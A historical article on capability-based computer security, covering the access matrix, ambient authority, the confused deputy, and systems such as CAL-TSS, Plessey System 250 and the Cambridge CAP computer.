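# The rise and marginalization of capability machines and operating systems

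## What a capability is and how it differs from a permission list

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object, such as a file, a block of memory or a printer, and carries the right to use it in specified ways. A program can use the object only if it holds the token. Dennis and Van Horn set out the idea at MIT in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), and over the next two decades universities and companies, including Plessey, IBM and Intel, built computers and operating systems around it. The systems that came to dominate instead keep an access control list (ACL) of permitted users with each file, and a program that a user starts can generally do whatever that user can do.

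Capabilities and permission lists are both ways to decide whether a running program may do what it requests. Early multi-user computers needed such controls mainly to keep one user's malice or error from harming the others. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pointed out that the same reasons apply just as well between programs. A bug in one module should not damage another, and the owner of a proprietary program may want to let customers call it without letting them read it.

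*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and write one score file. On Windows, Macintosh, PalmOS and the Unix variants of the time, the game could also delete any file the player could delete, search the player's email and use the machine to forward spam. An attacker who exploited a bug in the game could do the same.

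### The access matrix

Lampson's paper also supplied the standard picture of the problem, a table known as the access matrix. Its rows are the parties that want access, its columns are the objects, and each cell holds the permitted operations. Here is a small one with three programs and three files:

| | Source file | Statistics file | Billing file |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editor** | read, write | none | none |
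| **Compiler** | read | write | write |
| **Accounting program** | none | read | read, write |

A real matrix would have thousands of rows and columns, and nearly every cell would be blank, so no practical system stores all of it. Designers instead store it by column or by row. Each column, kept with its file, is an ACL. The billing file's ACL has an entry for the compiler (write) and one for the accounting program (read, write), and the operating system checks it when a program asks for the file. Each row, kept with its program, is a capability list, or C-list. The compiler's C-list has three entries, and each entry is a capability.

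Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) compares permission lists and capabilities to two ways of guarding a safe deposit box. The bank can keep a list of the people who may open the box and check each visitor's identity, or it can issue keys that the owner can lend to friends. With a list, the owner has to visit the bank to add a friend but can remove the name later. Keys make that visit unnecessary, but a friend may copy one before returning it.

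Capabilities and permission lists can record the same information from an access matrix, and researchers have long disputed whether this makes the two schemes equivalent. Working systems built on them differ in ways the matrix does not show.

One difference is how a program refers to an object. Under access control lists (ACLs), a program can name any file, and the system then looks up whether to allow the request. The name and the permission reach the operating system by separate routes. Under capabilities, a program names an object by pointing to an entry in its own capability list (C-list), so it cannot request an object it has no right to use. Levy gives the example of a call that writes a record to a file. The program passes a capability where a conventional program would pass a filename, and that one argument both identifies the file and shows that the write is allowed.

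The table also doesn't show who may change it. Lampson gave rules for this. A right could carry a "copy flag" that let its holder pass it on, and the owner of an object could grant any right to it. But *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) complains that most people remember and teach the table without the rules. The rules matter because a user who isn't on an object's access list may still be able to get added to it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the example of deciding whether a user called O'Hara could get at file X. One must check whether O'Hara is on the list, whether O'Hara can edit the list, whether O'Hara can change who edits the list, and so on up. In ACL systems the power to edit the list normally belongs to the object's owner, while in capability systems a holder can pass a capability to anyone the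 holder has a channel to.

An ACL has to name the parties it admits, but running programs start and stop too quickly for anyone to keep lists of them up to date, so in practice the lists name user accounts. Miller, Yee and Shapiro knew of no ACL system that treated each running program as a separate party. The matrix above, which has a row for each program, is therefore finer-grained than ACLs usually are.

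### Ambient authority and least authority

Two ordinary Unix commands for copying a file make the difference concrete. The example comes from Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro.

In the first, the user types `cp a b`. The shell, or command interpreter, starts the copy program and passes it the strings "a" and "b". The copy program then calls the operating system to open file "a" for reading and file "b" for writing, but supplies nothing to justify the request. The system looks up the names, identifies the account the program is running under, and checks that account's permissions.

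In the second, the user types `cat < a > b`. This time the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, which are small numbers that refer to entries in a table of open files that the operating system keeps. `cat` reads from one and writes to the other without receiving either file's name.

`cp` relies on ambient authority, which a program has automatically, usually because of whose account it runs under, without having to present a token. Miller, Yee and Shapiro compare it to a building where the doors have no keys and open for anyone judged worthy. Because the user might type any two file names, `cp` must already be able to reach every file the user might mean. The second program could do the same job with only the right to read one file and write another.

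That smaller grant follows the principle of least authority: each program should hold only the authority its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder called it "least privilege" and valued it because it limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to audit afterward. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro prefer "authority" because they want the term to include what a program can cause through other programs, as well as what it can access directly.

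Unix does not deliver the benefit, because it runs `cat` with the user's full authority as well, even when `cat` is given files that are already open. The example shows how little authority each command *could* run with, which depends on how the user's choice of file reaches the program. A fixed policy written before the program starts is a poor substitute, because nobody knows then which file the user will pick. Passing the program an open file when the user picks it gives it the access it needs without a policy.

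File descriptors are close to being capabilities, so conventional systems combine capabilities with permission lists. Lampson described this mixture in 1971. The system checks a list once, when a program opens a file, and then issues a capability that covers every later use. The problem is in the first step, where the system has only a name and an account to base its decision on.

### The confused deputy

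Excess authority is one hazard of separating names from permissions. Norm Hardy, who worked on the KeyKOS capability system, described another in a short paper of 1988. Miller, in his thesis *Robust Composition* (2006), credits it as the first explanation of why the two have to travel together. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, recounts an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It went like this:

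1. Customers ran a Fortran compiler that lived in a system directory named SYSX. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare changed the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write there, the company gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in its own directory.
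3. The company's billing records, (SYSX)BILL, sat in the same directory.
4. A customer who had come across that name supplied (SYSX)BILL as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. The system saw the license and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler is a deputy because it acts for its caller but also has its own authority. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for a caller who lacks it.

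Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some callers might have legitimate access to that directory, and the output code predated the directory's name. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then someone would have to revise the compiler every time another sensitive file turned up. The output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare granted the license, a change to a different part of the system.

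An ACL does not help. A UT Austin lecture, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, restates the case with a billing file whose ACL admits the compiler and excludes ordinary users. When the customer names the billing file, the system checks whether the compiler may write to it, and the check correctly passes. The system does not check whether the *customer* may write to the file, because nothing in the request prompts it to.

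A stricter ACL would have solved only part of the problem. If Tymshare had given the compiler permission for the statistics file alone, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and wiped out the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protecting. The compiler could not run purely on the customer's authority either, because then it could not record statistics at all.

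Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler state, for each request, which of its two authorities it was using. This fixed the immediate problem, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection, each with its own mechanism. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they included fourteen "ands" and "ors".

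In a capability system, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics. The customer passes in another capability for the debugging output file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one in, and typing the file's name has no effect because the compiler does not open files by name, so the compiler needs no special check on the output file.

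Even with this design, a badly written compiler could mix up its two tokens and send debugging output to the statistics file. Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that no security model stops people from writing bad programs. But the design does stop a caller from gaining access to an object merely by naming it. Hardy calls his story only "nearly true", and when he told it he was senior architect at Key Logic, the company developing KeyKOS. The argument hardly depends on the story's details, though. Stanford's operating systems course (2026) reduces the whole attack to a single command line, in which the billing file is given as the compiler's output file.

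### Keeping capabilities unforgeable

Capabilities protect objects only if programs cannot forge them. A capability is stored as a pattern of bits, typically an identifier for the object plus a field of access rights, so a program that could write that pattern freely could give itself access to anything. Designers have relied on three main defences against forgery.

The simplest way to prevent programs from forging capabilities is to keep each program's list of them, its C-list, in memory that only the operating system's kernel can write. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list, and any number without a matching entry produces an error. Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 proposal worked this way, as do Unix file descriptors. The scheme runs on ordinary hardware, but programs cannot store capabilities in their own lasting data structures as they can ordinary addresses. *Capability-Based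 Addressing* (Fabry, 1974) raised this objection to the 1966 design.

The other two defences have the processor do the checking, and the first does it by segment. A segment is a block of memory with a base address and a length, which the machine addresses as a unit. Some machines, including Plessey's System 250, mark each segment when they create it as holding either capabilities or data, and have separate processor registers for each. Ordinary instructions can copy data only into data segments, so arithmetic can never produce a capability. This method needs no special memory, and it lets capabilities be longer than ordinary words, which was useful when they ran to 64 bits or more. But most objects contain both capabilities and data, so a single record needs two segments and an extra capability to link them.

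Tagged memory lets a program keep capabilities and data side by side instead of in separate segments. Every word has at least one extra bit that says whether the word is a genuine capability. The processor copies the tag when it copies a word, marks the results of arithmetic as plain data, and checks the tag before using a word as the address of a segment. A program that tampers with a capability is therefore left with a number it can't use as an address. Tagging requires memory with room for the tags. Fabry expected it to win in the long run, arguing that the advantages of separate segments came from the technology of the day, while some of their disadvantages were inherent.

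A few systems do not keep capabilities in protected storage. In Amoeba, a distributed operating system, a capability includes a cryptographic check value that is impractical to guess, so it can be sent between machines as ordinary data. The drawback, according to the Stanford notes, is that it is hard to control where such a capability is sent next.

### Domains, confinement and revocation

A running program's domain is the set of objects it can reach. Dennis and Van Horn called this a sphere of protection. In a capability system, the program's capability list (C-list) defines its domain. A conventional program has a single domain, so each procedure it calls can access all of the program's memory and files.

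Capability systems can provide finer-grained protection by running a protected procedure in its own domain, which shields caller and procedure from each other. In Levy's example, a user holds a capability that identifies a shared calendar, but only the calendar's own procedures can read or alter its data. In the hardware Fabry describes, the caller gets a capability with only "enter" rights, which let it start the procedure at one fixed point and do nothing else. On entry, the processor gives the procedure access to its own segment and any capabilities stored there. Each call to a protected procedure is a domain crossing, and a system made of many small ones performs so many crossings that their speed matters.

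Confinement means preventing a program from passing on the data or authority it is given. A taxpayer might want confinement when running a borrowed tax program on private income figures.

An owner can revoke, or take back, access granted through an ACL by deleting a line from the list. A capability is held in the recipient's C-list and may have been copied to others, so an owner who may want to revoke it has to plan ahead, for instance by granting access only to a go-between that the owner can later switch off.

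## The 1966 proposal and the first attempts to build it

Dennis and Van Horn first presented their proposal at a conference in California in August 1965, a few months before they published it. It concerned "multiprogrammed computer systems", in which one machine runs many people's work at once. Their examples were the American Airlines reservation system, NASA's computers for monitoring crewed space flights, and the time-sharing system at Project MAC, the MIT research program that supported their work.

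Besides protection, the users of such a machine wanted to run one another's programs and share data without keeping duplicate copies. Demand for memory kept changing, so the system had to move programs and data around while people were using them. Giving each user a fixed slice of memory would have protected users from one another, but made sharing awkward and left memory idle.

Dennis and Van Horn traced their C-list to the "program reference table" of the Burroughs B5000, a commercial computer of the early 1960s. A B5000 program reached its segments through entries in this table called descriptors, which recorded each segment's location and length. Levy's chapter *Early Capability Architectures* remarks that in one sense a capability is just a new name for a descriptor. The 1966 proposal extended the idea mainly by applying it more widely. A C-list entry could refer to a device, a directory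 or another user's service as well as to memory. Objects could outlive the program that made them, and users could add their own protected services.

### The supervisor

The proposal describes a supervisor, the core of hardware and software on which all other programs would run. Dennis and Van Horn specified the operations, called meta-instructions, that programs could request from the supervisor, but did not specify how it would work internally.

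A process is a single thread of execution, and a computation is a set of processes that share one C-list. Programs refer to a word by a pair of numbers, [i, a], rather than by a raw memory address. The number i is the position of a segment's capability in the C-list, and a is the position of the word within that segment. If the C-list has no entry i, or the segment is too short to contain word a, the supervisor suspends the process.

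Each capability contains a pointer to an object. For this pointer, Dennis and Van Horn suggested a unique code assigned when the object is created rather than a hardware address, because the system must be free to move the object. For a segment, the capability also records whether the holder may read, write or execute it. Execute-only access lets a program run a procedure without reading or copying its code. An ownership bit shows whether the holder owns the object and may therefore delete it or decide who else can use it.

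A computation can also create a subordinate domain, called an inferior sphere in the proposal, mainly for debugging. A program under test is likely to be faulty and could destroy the programmer's files if it ran with the debugger's own C-list. The debugger instead executes `create sphere`, which makes a domain with an empty C-list, and then uses `grant` to copy in each capability the program needs, optionally with reduced access rights. It cannot grant access that it lacks itself.

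If the program misuses a capability, the supervisor suspends it and starts a process in the debugger's domain to handle the error. The debugger can then read and change most of the program's saved state and let the program continue. It cannot change the part that identifies the program's C-list, because it could then attach the program to someone else's list.

### An ENTER call, step by step

Inferior spheres protect a debugger from the program it is testing, but they don't protect the program from the debugger. Protected procedures are for cases where both sides need protection. One of Dennis and Van Horn's examples is a routine that updates a database for many users. Callers must not be able to write to the database directly. They must also start the routine at a proper entry point, because jumping into the middle could scramble the data.

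The routine's owner first executes `create entry`, giving the location of the first entry point and the size of the range that callers may use. This produces an entry capability, which also contains a pointer to the owner's C-list. The owner then makes copies available to users. Suppose a caller has the entry capability at position 5 in its C-list and a segment of new records at position 8. A call proceeds as follows:

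1. The caller executes `enter 5, 2, 8`. The 5 selects the entry capability, the 2 selects an entry point by its distance from the first, and the 8 selects a capability to pass as an argument.
2. The supervisor checks that the chosen entry point is within the permitted range.
3. It suspends the caller and creates a new process that uses the owner's C-list, which includes write access to the database.
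4. It adds two capabilities to that list: a copy of the caller's capability for the new records, and a capability for the suspended caller.
5. The new process starts at the chosen entry point. Its registers otherwise hold what the caller's held, so the caller can pass ordinary numbers this way.
6. The routine reads the records, updates the database and places any result in the caller's saved registers.
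7. The routine executes `continue`, which wakes the caller and deletes the capability for it. The caller carries on with its own C-list and still has no access to the database.

A call passes only one capability, but it can be for a directory that contains many others. The called routine can access nothing else of the caller's except the caller's saved registers. However, it can store its copy of the argument in its own directory and keep using the caller's segment after the call ends, which is the simplest form of the revocation problem.

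### Sharing through directories

Positions in a C-list mean nothing to people, who also need their work to last between sessions. The proposal therefore includes directories, in which each entry pairs a text name with a capability. Every user has a root directory, and the supervisor puts a capability for it in the C-list of each computation it starts for that user. A file is simply a segment that someone has kept, and it lasts until its owner deletes it or nobody holds a capability for it.

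Directories also solved a problem with borrowed programs. At Project MAC, an object's full name began with its owner's name, which programs left out to save space. The system filled in the name of whoever was running the program. When a second user borrowed a program, it therefore looked for its own parts among the borrower's files, where it would usually find nothing and might occasionally find an unrelated file of the same name. In the proposal, a program looks up names relative to a directory for which it holds a capability, so a borrowed program can keep using its author's directory.

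To reach another user's objects, a computation executes `link` with that user's name and receives a capability for the user's root directory. It can then follow any entry marked "free" but none marked "private". Levy points out that a free entry is open to everyone on the system, so its owner cannot limit access to selected users.

Dennis and Van Horn offered a more selective method. The lender publishes an entry capability for a protected procedure, and the borrower calls it. The procedure gets the identity of the user who owns the calling computation from the supervisor, and returns the requested capability if that user is allowed to have it. But every lender then needs a program to handle requests, and that program grants access based on the user's identity, much as an ACL does.

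Lampson's *Dynamic protection structures* (1969) described a special kind of capability called an access key, which a program presents as authorization to obtain other capabilities. CAL-TSS, a system built at Berkeley, used access keys in its directories. Each directory entry had a list of locks, and a program could use the entry only by presenting a key that matched one of them. An owner could share an object with selected people by giving only them a matching key.

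### The MIT and Chicago machines

A time-sharing system at MIT was the first to use Dennis and Van Horn's operations. According to Levy, it ran on a modified PDP-1 minicomputer with 12K words of memory and served five typewriter terminals. Capabilities controlled access to relatively large resources such as terminals, tapes and files, rather than to individual memory segments. The operating system kept each program's C-list in a part of the program's address space that the program could not read or alter.

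The MIT builders found that protected procedures also needed a way to identify which object each caller was allowed to use. A mail service, for example, handles many people's mailboxes, so each call must indicate which mailbox the caller may open. On the PDP-1, a service could issue a different version of its entry capability for each object it managed. Each version contained a number that the service received on every call and the caller could not change. The number was six bits long, which limited a service to 64 objects, but that was tolerable with five terminals. Students used the system until the mid-1970s, but this is weak evidence that capabilities could support a large user community, since the system had few users and, in Levy's view, capabilities were not central to its design.

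A group at the University of Chicago began a much more ambitious project in 1967. Their Multicomputer, later called the Magic Number Machine, was the first attempt to build capabilities into hardware and software together. It had sixteen registers for data and six for capabilities. Before using a segment, a program had to load the segment's capability into one of the six. Each instruction that referred to memory specified a capability register and an offset. The hardware added the offset to the segment's base address and checked that the result lay inside the segment and that the capability allowed that kind of access.

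Each capability on the Chicago machine contained its segment's physical address, contrary to Dennis and Van Horn's advice, so moving a segment meant finding and correcting every capability for it. Because crossing between domains was slow, the designers also gave up some of the protection that capabilities were meant to supply. A protected procedure ran in its caller's domain with some private capabilities added, which protected the procedure from its caller but left the caller exposed to the procedure.

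The Chicago group ran out of money before they finished the machine. Their design influenced the Plessey System 250 as well as CAL-TSS.

### CAL-TSS and the Master Object Table

In 1968 the computer center at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to build a time-sharing system for its Control Data 6400. It hoped to replace SCOPE, the manufacturer's batch operating system. Sturgis (1971), in *CAL TSS Report*, listed students and other "light" users among the system's intended users. Lampson and Sturgis (1976), in *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, recalled that a rough calculation had suggested the machine could serve 200 such users at once. The system was also supposed to run existing Fortran jobs unchanged and to support large, complicated programs.

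The project was small. Sturgis, who worked on it from the start and was its last director, wrote in *A Postmortem for a Time Sharing System* (1974) that it began with a faculty adviser and four programmers, two of them half-time. He estimated the total effort at about 30 person-years, although he and Lampson later gave a figure of about 20. Multics, a better-known time-sharing project of the period, took 150 to 200.

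The 6400 was not designed for this kind of system. It had 32K words of main memory, half of what the designers had assumed. It also had 300K words of "extended core storage", which could exchange blocks of data with main memory very quickly but could not run programs. The hardware could confine a program to one continuous stretch of each memory and offered no other protection, so the kernel had to enforce capabilities in software.

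CAL-TSS improved on the Chicago design in how capabilities located objects. The kernel gave every new object a unique identifier, which it never reused, and an entry in a central Master Object Table. The entry held the object's identifier and current address. A capability held the same identifier and the entry's position in the table, but no address. To follow a capability, the kernel went to the entry, compared the two identifiers and, if they matched, used the address.

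This made objects easy to move, because the kernel had only one address to update however many capabilities existed. Deleting an object was also simple. Old capabilities for it could remain in C-lists across the system, but the kernel would reject them because their identifiers no longer matched anything in the table. Without that check, an old capability might have given access to a new object that had taken over the same entry. But the table's size was fixed, so the system could run out of entries while it still had memory to spare.

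### Why C-lists could not go to disk

The builders divided CAL-TSS into layers so that the kernel would keep working even if the software above it was faulty. The kernel managed objects in extended core storage and treated the disk as an ordinary device for reading and writing bits. A higher layer, the user system, moved objects to and from the disk.

This worked for files, which consist of plain data, but not for C-lists. If the user system copied a C-list to disk as bits and removed it from memory, it could restore the list only by having the kernel create a new one, and the capabilities that other programs held for the old C-list would not refer to the new one. Some of the capabilities inside the list might also be for objects that were still on disk, and the kernel could not make a capability for an object that was not in memory. The only remedy the designers could think of was to let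 the user system turn arbitrary bits into capabilities. Any error in the user system could then have forged capabilities, and the kernel could no longer have protected itself.

The CAL-TSS designers settled for two classes of object. Files and directories could go to disk, but C-lists, processes and most other kernel objects could not. Those objects disappeared whenever the system stopped, which happened at least once a day. The designers thought this was reasonable because such objects seemed to matter only while someone was logged in. But some of them, such as the ones used to communicate with printers and other devices, had to reappear after every restart, and the team had to invent special mechanisms for them. The objects that could not leave memory also took up a significant amount of extended core storage, which was the resource that ran out first. By the end of its development, CAL-TSS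 could support about 15 users, with processor capacity to spare.

Dennis and Van Horn had wanted programs to refer to long-lived and short-lived objects in the same way, and CAL-TSS did not achieve this. By 1976, five years after the project ended, Lampson and Sturgis believed they had a solution. An object would keep its identifier while it was on disk, so that capabilities for it remained valid. The user system could manufacture capabilities, but only for objects in a region set aside for it, which would protect the kernel's own objects. To restore a C-list, the user system would rebuild it under a temporary identity and then swap it into place in a single step. Lampson and Sturgis expected this to be fairly easy to implement.

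### What Lampson and Sturgis thought went wrong

The computer center never put CAL-TSS into full service, because after three years it was still too inefficient and too hard to use. Lampson and Sturgis gave three reasons. First, the system contained too many untested ideas, and the team had no time to rebuild the parts that performed badly, as large projects usually must. Second, the managers were inexperienced, so the team spent effort on interesting rather than essential work and sometimes kept going with designs it knew were flawed. Third, the team mistook a kernel for an operating system, so it underestimated the work needed to make CAL-TSS usable by ordinary programmers.

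Capabilities did cause some of the slowness. Every operation on an object required a call to the kernel, which took at least 250 microseconds. The same machine could fetch two numbers from memory, add them and store the result in about four microseconds. When a program read a disk file at full speed, small and frequent kernel operations took up about half of its running time. Switching to another domain took even longer but happened less often. Lampson and Sturgis thought that special treatment for the most common operations could have halved the time they took, but that the only real solution was hardware support.

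Other causes had little to do with capabilities. The designers tried to imitate memory-mapping hardware, which the 6400 lacked, by copying blocks between its two memories, and Sturgis called the result "a disaster". They also wanted to charge every cost to a particular user. Because nobody could fairly be billed for data that no user had asked to keep in memory, CAL-TSS normally discarded its in-memory copy of data from disk as soon as a program had finished with it. It therefore had to keep rereading popular files, including directories.

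Lampson and Sturgis nevertheless judged capabilities "very successful", apart from the trouble with the disk. They were assessing their own design, but the crash records partly support their view of the kernel. In the last three months, when several users were on the system for at least eight hours each working day, they recorded 18 crashes. Fourteen began in software above the kernel and left the kernel in good order. They blamed three on hardware and could not explain the last.

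In about three person-months, the team wrote a simulator for SCOPE that ran as an ordinary user program. A large variety of existing SCOPE programs worked on it without changes, so compatibility was not the main obstacle either. But because those programs made no direct use of the new system's features, the simulator gave their owners little reason to switch.

Documents in the Computer History Museum's *CAL TSS Archive* (2025) record the project's decline. Jim Gray resigned as director in June 1970, calling the job "thankless, draining, mundane, and unpleasant". In August 1971 the system was available for only four hours each weekday afternoon. The center began charging for the system on October 25 and had shut it down by November 29, after a decision in the Chancellor's office. *CAL Timesharing System (1968-1971)*, a notice of a project history by programmers Paul McJones and David Redell,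 reports that the system had dozens of users and that the money ran out just as it became fully functional. Berkeley kept one of its two 6400s until 1982. That machine ran a local version of SCOPE, according to *CAL Time-Sharing System*, an article on a computer history wiki.

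## Plessey System 250 and Cambridge CAP

The designers of CAL-TSS had to enforce capabilities in software and thought only hardware support could make the system fast. Two British machines of the 1970s had that support. Plessey, an electronics and telecommunications company, built System 250 to control telephone exchanges. The University of Cambridge built the CAP computer to test whether capabilities could protect a complete general-purpose operating system.

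Both machines took their basic idea from the unfinished Chicago computer. Maurice Wilkes, who headed Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, learned about capabilities on visits to Chicago and described them in a book on time-sharing. Levy's chapter *The Plessey System 250* recounts that Wilkes sent a draft of the book to Jack Cotton at Plessey, who added capabilities to a design already under way. Fabry, who had worked on the Chicago machine, later advised Plessey. System 250 became the first working computer with capability hardware and the first to be sold commercially.

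### Capabilities as a way to contain faults

Plessey wanted System 250 to run for an average of 50 years between failures. Engineers also had to be able to test, modify and upgrade an exchange while it was handling calls. The machine therefore combined up to eight processors with up to eight memory modules, and any processor could take over from one that failed.

Sharing memory in this way meant that one faulty processor could ruin another's work. Capabilities reduced the danger by limiting each process to the segments it needed, so an error often showed up as an illegal access before it could spread. Plessey's engineers were more concerned with faults than with dishonest users. *Plessey System 250 ICC Papers 1972*, the set that Cosserat, Hamer-Hodges and colleagues presented at a conference in Washington, includes one paper on fault recovery and another on reliability.

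Capabilities also made one-bit errors more dangerous. An error in a capability could give access to a segment belonging to any process in the system, whereas an error in an address issued by a program on a conventional machine with virtual memory is unlikely to affect anyone else's data. The hardware that stored and moved capabilities therefore needed careful error checking.

### From a stored capability to a memory address

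A System 250 capability has two forms. In memory it is a single 24-bit word, with eight bits for access rights and sixteen for a position in the System Capability Table. All the processors share this table, which serves the same purpose as the Master Object Table in CAL-TSS. It has one entry for each segment, containing the segment's base address, its size (or limit), and a checksum.

To use a segment, a program first loads the segment's capability into one of eight capability registers, where the capability expands to 48 bits and holds the base address, limit and rights. The example below uses invented numbers to show one memory access.

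1. The program has a capability that grants the right to read data and refers to entry 37 of the table. It executes a `LOAD CAPABILITY` instruction to put this capability in register C2.
2. The hardware looks up entry 37 and finds a base address of 20,000 and a limit of 500 words.
3. It fills C2 with the base, the limit and the read right. It also saves the number 37 separately, so that it can turn the register's contents back into a 24-bit capability later.
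4. The program asks for the word at offset 40 in C2's segment, plus whatever is in an index register, which contains 60.
5. The hardware adds 40 and 60, checks that the result, 100, is within the limit of 500, and checks that C2 allows reading.
6. It adds 100 to the base and fetches the word at address 20,100.

If the index register had contained 470, the total of 510 would have been past the end of the segment and the hardware would have rejected the access. It would also have rejected a write at any offset. The hardware needs the table only for the first use of a segment. Further accesses through C2 repeat steps 4 to 6, which need no extra memory reads.

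As in CAL-TSS, moving a segment does not change the capabilities in memory. The operating system updates only the table entry and any capability registers in use at the time.

Plessey also found a way to keep capabilities on disk, which CAL-TSS never managed. A table position such as 37 would be unreliable there, because the system might give entry 37 to another segment in the meantime. A capability on disk therefore contains the segment's disk address, which no other segment can have at the same time. When the operating system moves a capability segment between memory and disk, it converts every capability in it to the other form. A background program searches memory and disk for capabilities and frees the table entries and segments that none of them refer to.

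### Protected calls without a privileged mode

Most processors have a privileged mode, in which the operating system can change the registers that control access to memory. Neither System 250 nor CAP had such a mode. *The Cambridge CAP Computer and Its Operating System* (Wilkes and Needham, 1979) likens the two approaches to ways of preventing the unauthorized firing of a gun. A conventional machine lets only trusted people load the gun, while a capability machine lets anyone load it but guards the ammunition. Any program may load a capability register, but only with a genuine capability.

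System 250's operating system was a collection of protected procedures, and any program could add more in the same way. Input and output needed no special instructions because each device appeared as a region of memory. A program controlled a device through a capability for that region.

Every domain has a Central Capability Block, a segment that lists its capabilities. A service gives its customers an enter capability for its block, which lets them call the procedures listed there but not read the list. The `CALL` instruction then works as follows:

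1. The caller specifies the enter capability and the position in the block of the procedure it wants.
2. The hardware saves the caller's place in its program, along with registers C6 and C7, which refer to the caller's own block and code.
3. It loads C6 with a capability for the service's block and C7 with one for the procedure's code.
4. The procedure runs with access to everything its own block lists.
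5. A `RETURN` instruction restores the caller's C6, C7 and place in the program.

The hardware does not change capability registers C0 to C4 during a procedure call, so they are a quick way to pass arguments. But the procedure can also use any other capabilities the caller left in them, and the caller can later use any that the procedure leaves there. A careful programmer could clear the registers before the call. Levy considered this an unusual burden on callers and attributed the design to a wish for speed.

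### Where Plessey's machine was used, and why it had no successor

Levy wrote in 1984 that military communications systems in Britain were still using System 250. One of them was probably Ptarmigan, the British Army's mobile telephone network, which later accounts say used the computer. The Army began working on the network with Plessey in 1973, according to the Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Radio transmitter from Ptarmigan communications system, 1985-2010*. Ptarmigan was digital and tracked users as they moved around the battlefield, and the Army could add, remove and relocate its transmitters. In October 1980 a defence minister told the House of Lords that Plessey was the prime contractor and that the project would cost several hundred million pounds (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 October 1980 vol 414 c195WA*, 1980). That figure covered the whole network, so it doesn't show how many computers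 Plessey sold.

Plessey originally intended the System 250 for public telephony, but Britain's exchanges began moving to System X in 1980. Plessey developed System X jointly with the Post Office and two other manufacturers, so it probably had little chance to use a controller of its own.

Levy gives no reason why Plessey did not build a general-purpose capability computer, but System 250 would have been a poor starting point. He thought its narrow purpose was probably the key to any success it had, because it let the designers rely on a few simple mechanisms. Some of these would have been awkward in a general-purpose machine. Devices could not transfer data on their own, which put an extra load on the processors. *Architectural Features of System 250* (England 1972) explains that a process carried out each transfer itself, so there were no disk interrupts. Wilkes and Needham also pointed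 out that each instruction refers to a fixed capability register, which made it extremely difficult to use a data structure that spanned several segments. Programmers writing all the software for one telephone exchange could design around this, but customers with existing programs could not have done so easily.

### CAP and the Process Resource List

Wilkes and Roger Needham started the CAP project in 1970 and built the machine solely for research on memory protection. It was in use from 1976, including by people outside the research group. In *The Cambridge CAP Computer and its protection system*, Needham and Walker (1977) wrote that the aim was to give each module of a program access to exactly the data it needs to work correctly. A segment could be as short as a single word.

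An instruction in a CAP program gives an address such as 4/3/26, which means word 26 of the segment whose capability is in slot 3 of capability segment 4. The processor finds the capability from this address, so programs do not load capability registers.

The capability in slot 3 does not contain a memory address. It points to an entry in the Process Resource List, a table of everything that any procedure in the process might use. That entry points in turn to a capability belonging to the parent process. At the top of the tree is a process called the Master Coordinator, and only its own list contains real memory addresses. For an ordinary user's process, which is one level below the Master Coordinator, the processor has to read four entries. Each can narrow the access that the next one allows, as in this invented example:

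| Entry | Starts at | Size | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in the program's capability segment | 200 | 300 | read |
| Entry in the Process Resource List | 0 | 1,000 | read, write |
| Capability in the Master Coordinator's capability segment | 1,000 | 1,000 | read, write |
| Entry in the Master Coordinator's list | 50,000 | 4,000 | read, write |

Each starting point is relative to the segment in the row below it, except the last, which is a real address. The processor adds them all to the offset of 26 and gets 51,226. The program can read this word but not write to it, because a right applies only if every entry grants it. Without some shortcut, each memory reference a program made would require four extra ones.

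This long chain was meant to let any process create and control others. A parent writes its child's Process Resource List as ordinary data, without help from the operating system. This is safe because every entry must lead back to a capability the parent already has. In most capability systems, a parent must call the supervisor to put a capability in its child's list.

The chain also made it easy to move segments to disk. Every route from a user's process to a segment passed through one capability in the Master Coordinator's capability segments. When the system removed the segment from memory, it invalidated that capability, so the next attempt to use the segment failed and prompted the system to bring it back.

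### The capability unit

CAP avoids most of the extra references with a capability unit, a small, fast store that holds the results of recent searches. Each of its 64 registers contains a segment's real base address, its size and the rights that remain at the end of the chain. When a program uses an address, the unit checks its registers four at a time. If it finds a match, the access proceeds without extra references.

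If there is no match, the processor's microprogram, the low-level code that carries out CAP's instructions, follows the chain, stores the result in the unit and tries the instruction again. The segments in the chain need registers of their own, so an instruction may take several attempts.

When a program calls a protected procedure in another domain, the unit can also keep the results that belong to the caller's domain. It hides them during the call and makes them available again when the procedure returns, so the caller does not have to start over after a short call.

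Wilkes and Needham had expected 64 registers to be generous but found them only adequate. One reason was that each procedure had its own names for segments. Nearly every procedure used the segments of the Algol 68C language's support software, so the unit could hold several copies of the same result under different names. Levy adds in his chapter *The Cambridge CAP Computer* that the unit also had to keep registers for the lists and capability segments of every process in the chain, which would have made deep trees of processes impractical.

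### Building an operating system from protected procedures

The CAP operating system consisted entirely of protected procedures, each typically about 200 lines of source code. A program called one with an `ENTER` instruction, which replaced five of the process's capability segments. Three of the new segments belonged to the procedure: one for its code, one for its working storage in that process, and one for the particular object it managed. The fourth held the caller's arguments, and the fifth was for arguments to any procedure called in turn. `RETURN` restored the old segments. Because capabilities passed between caller and procedure only as arguments and results, CAP did not have System 250's problem of capabilities left behind in registers.

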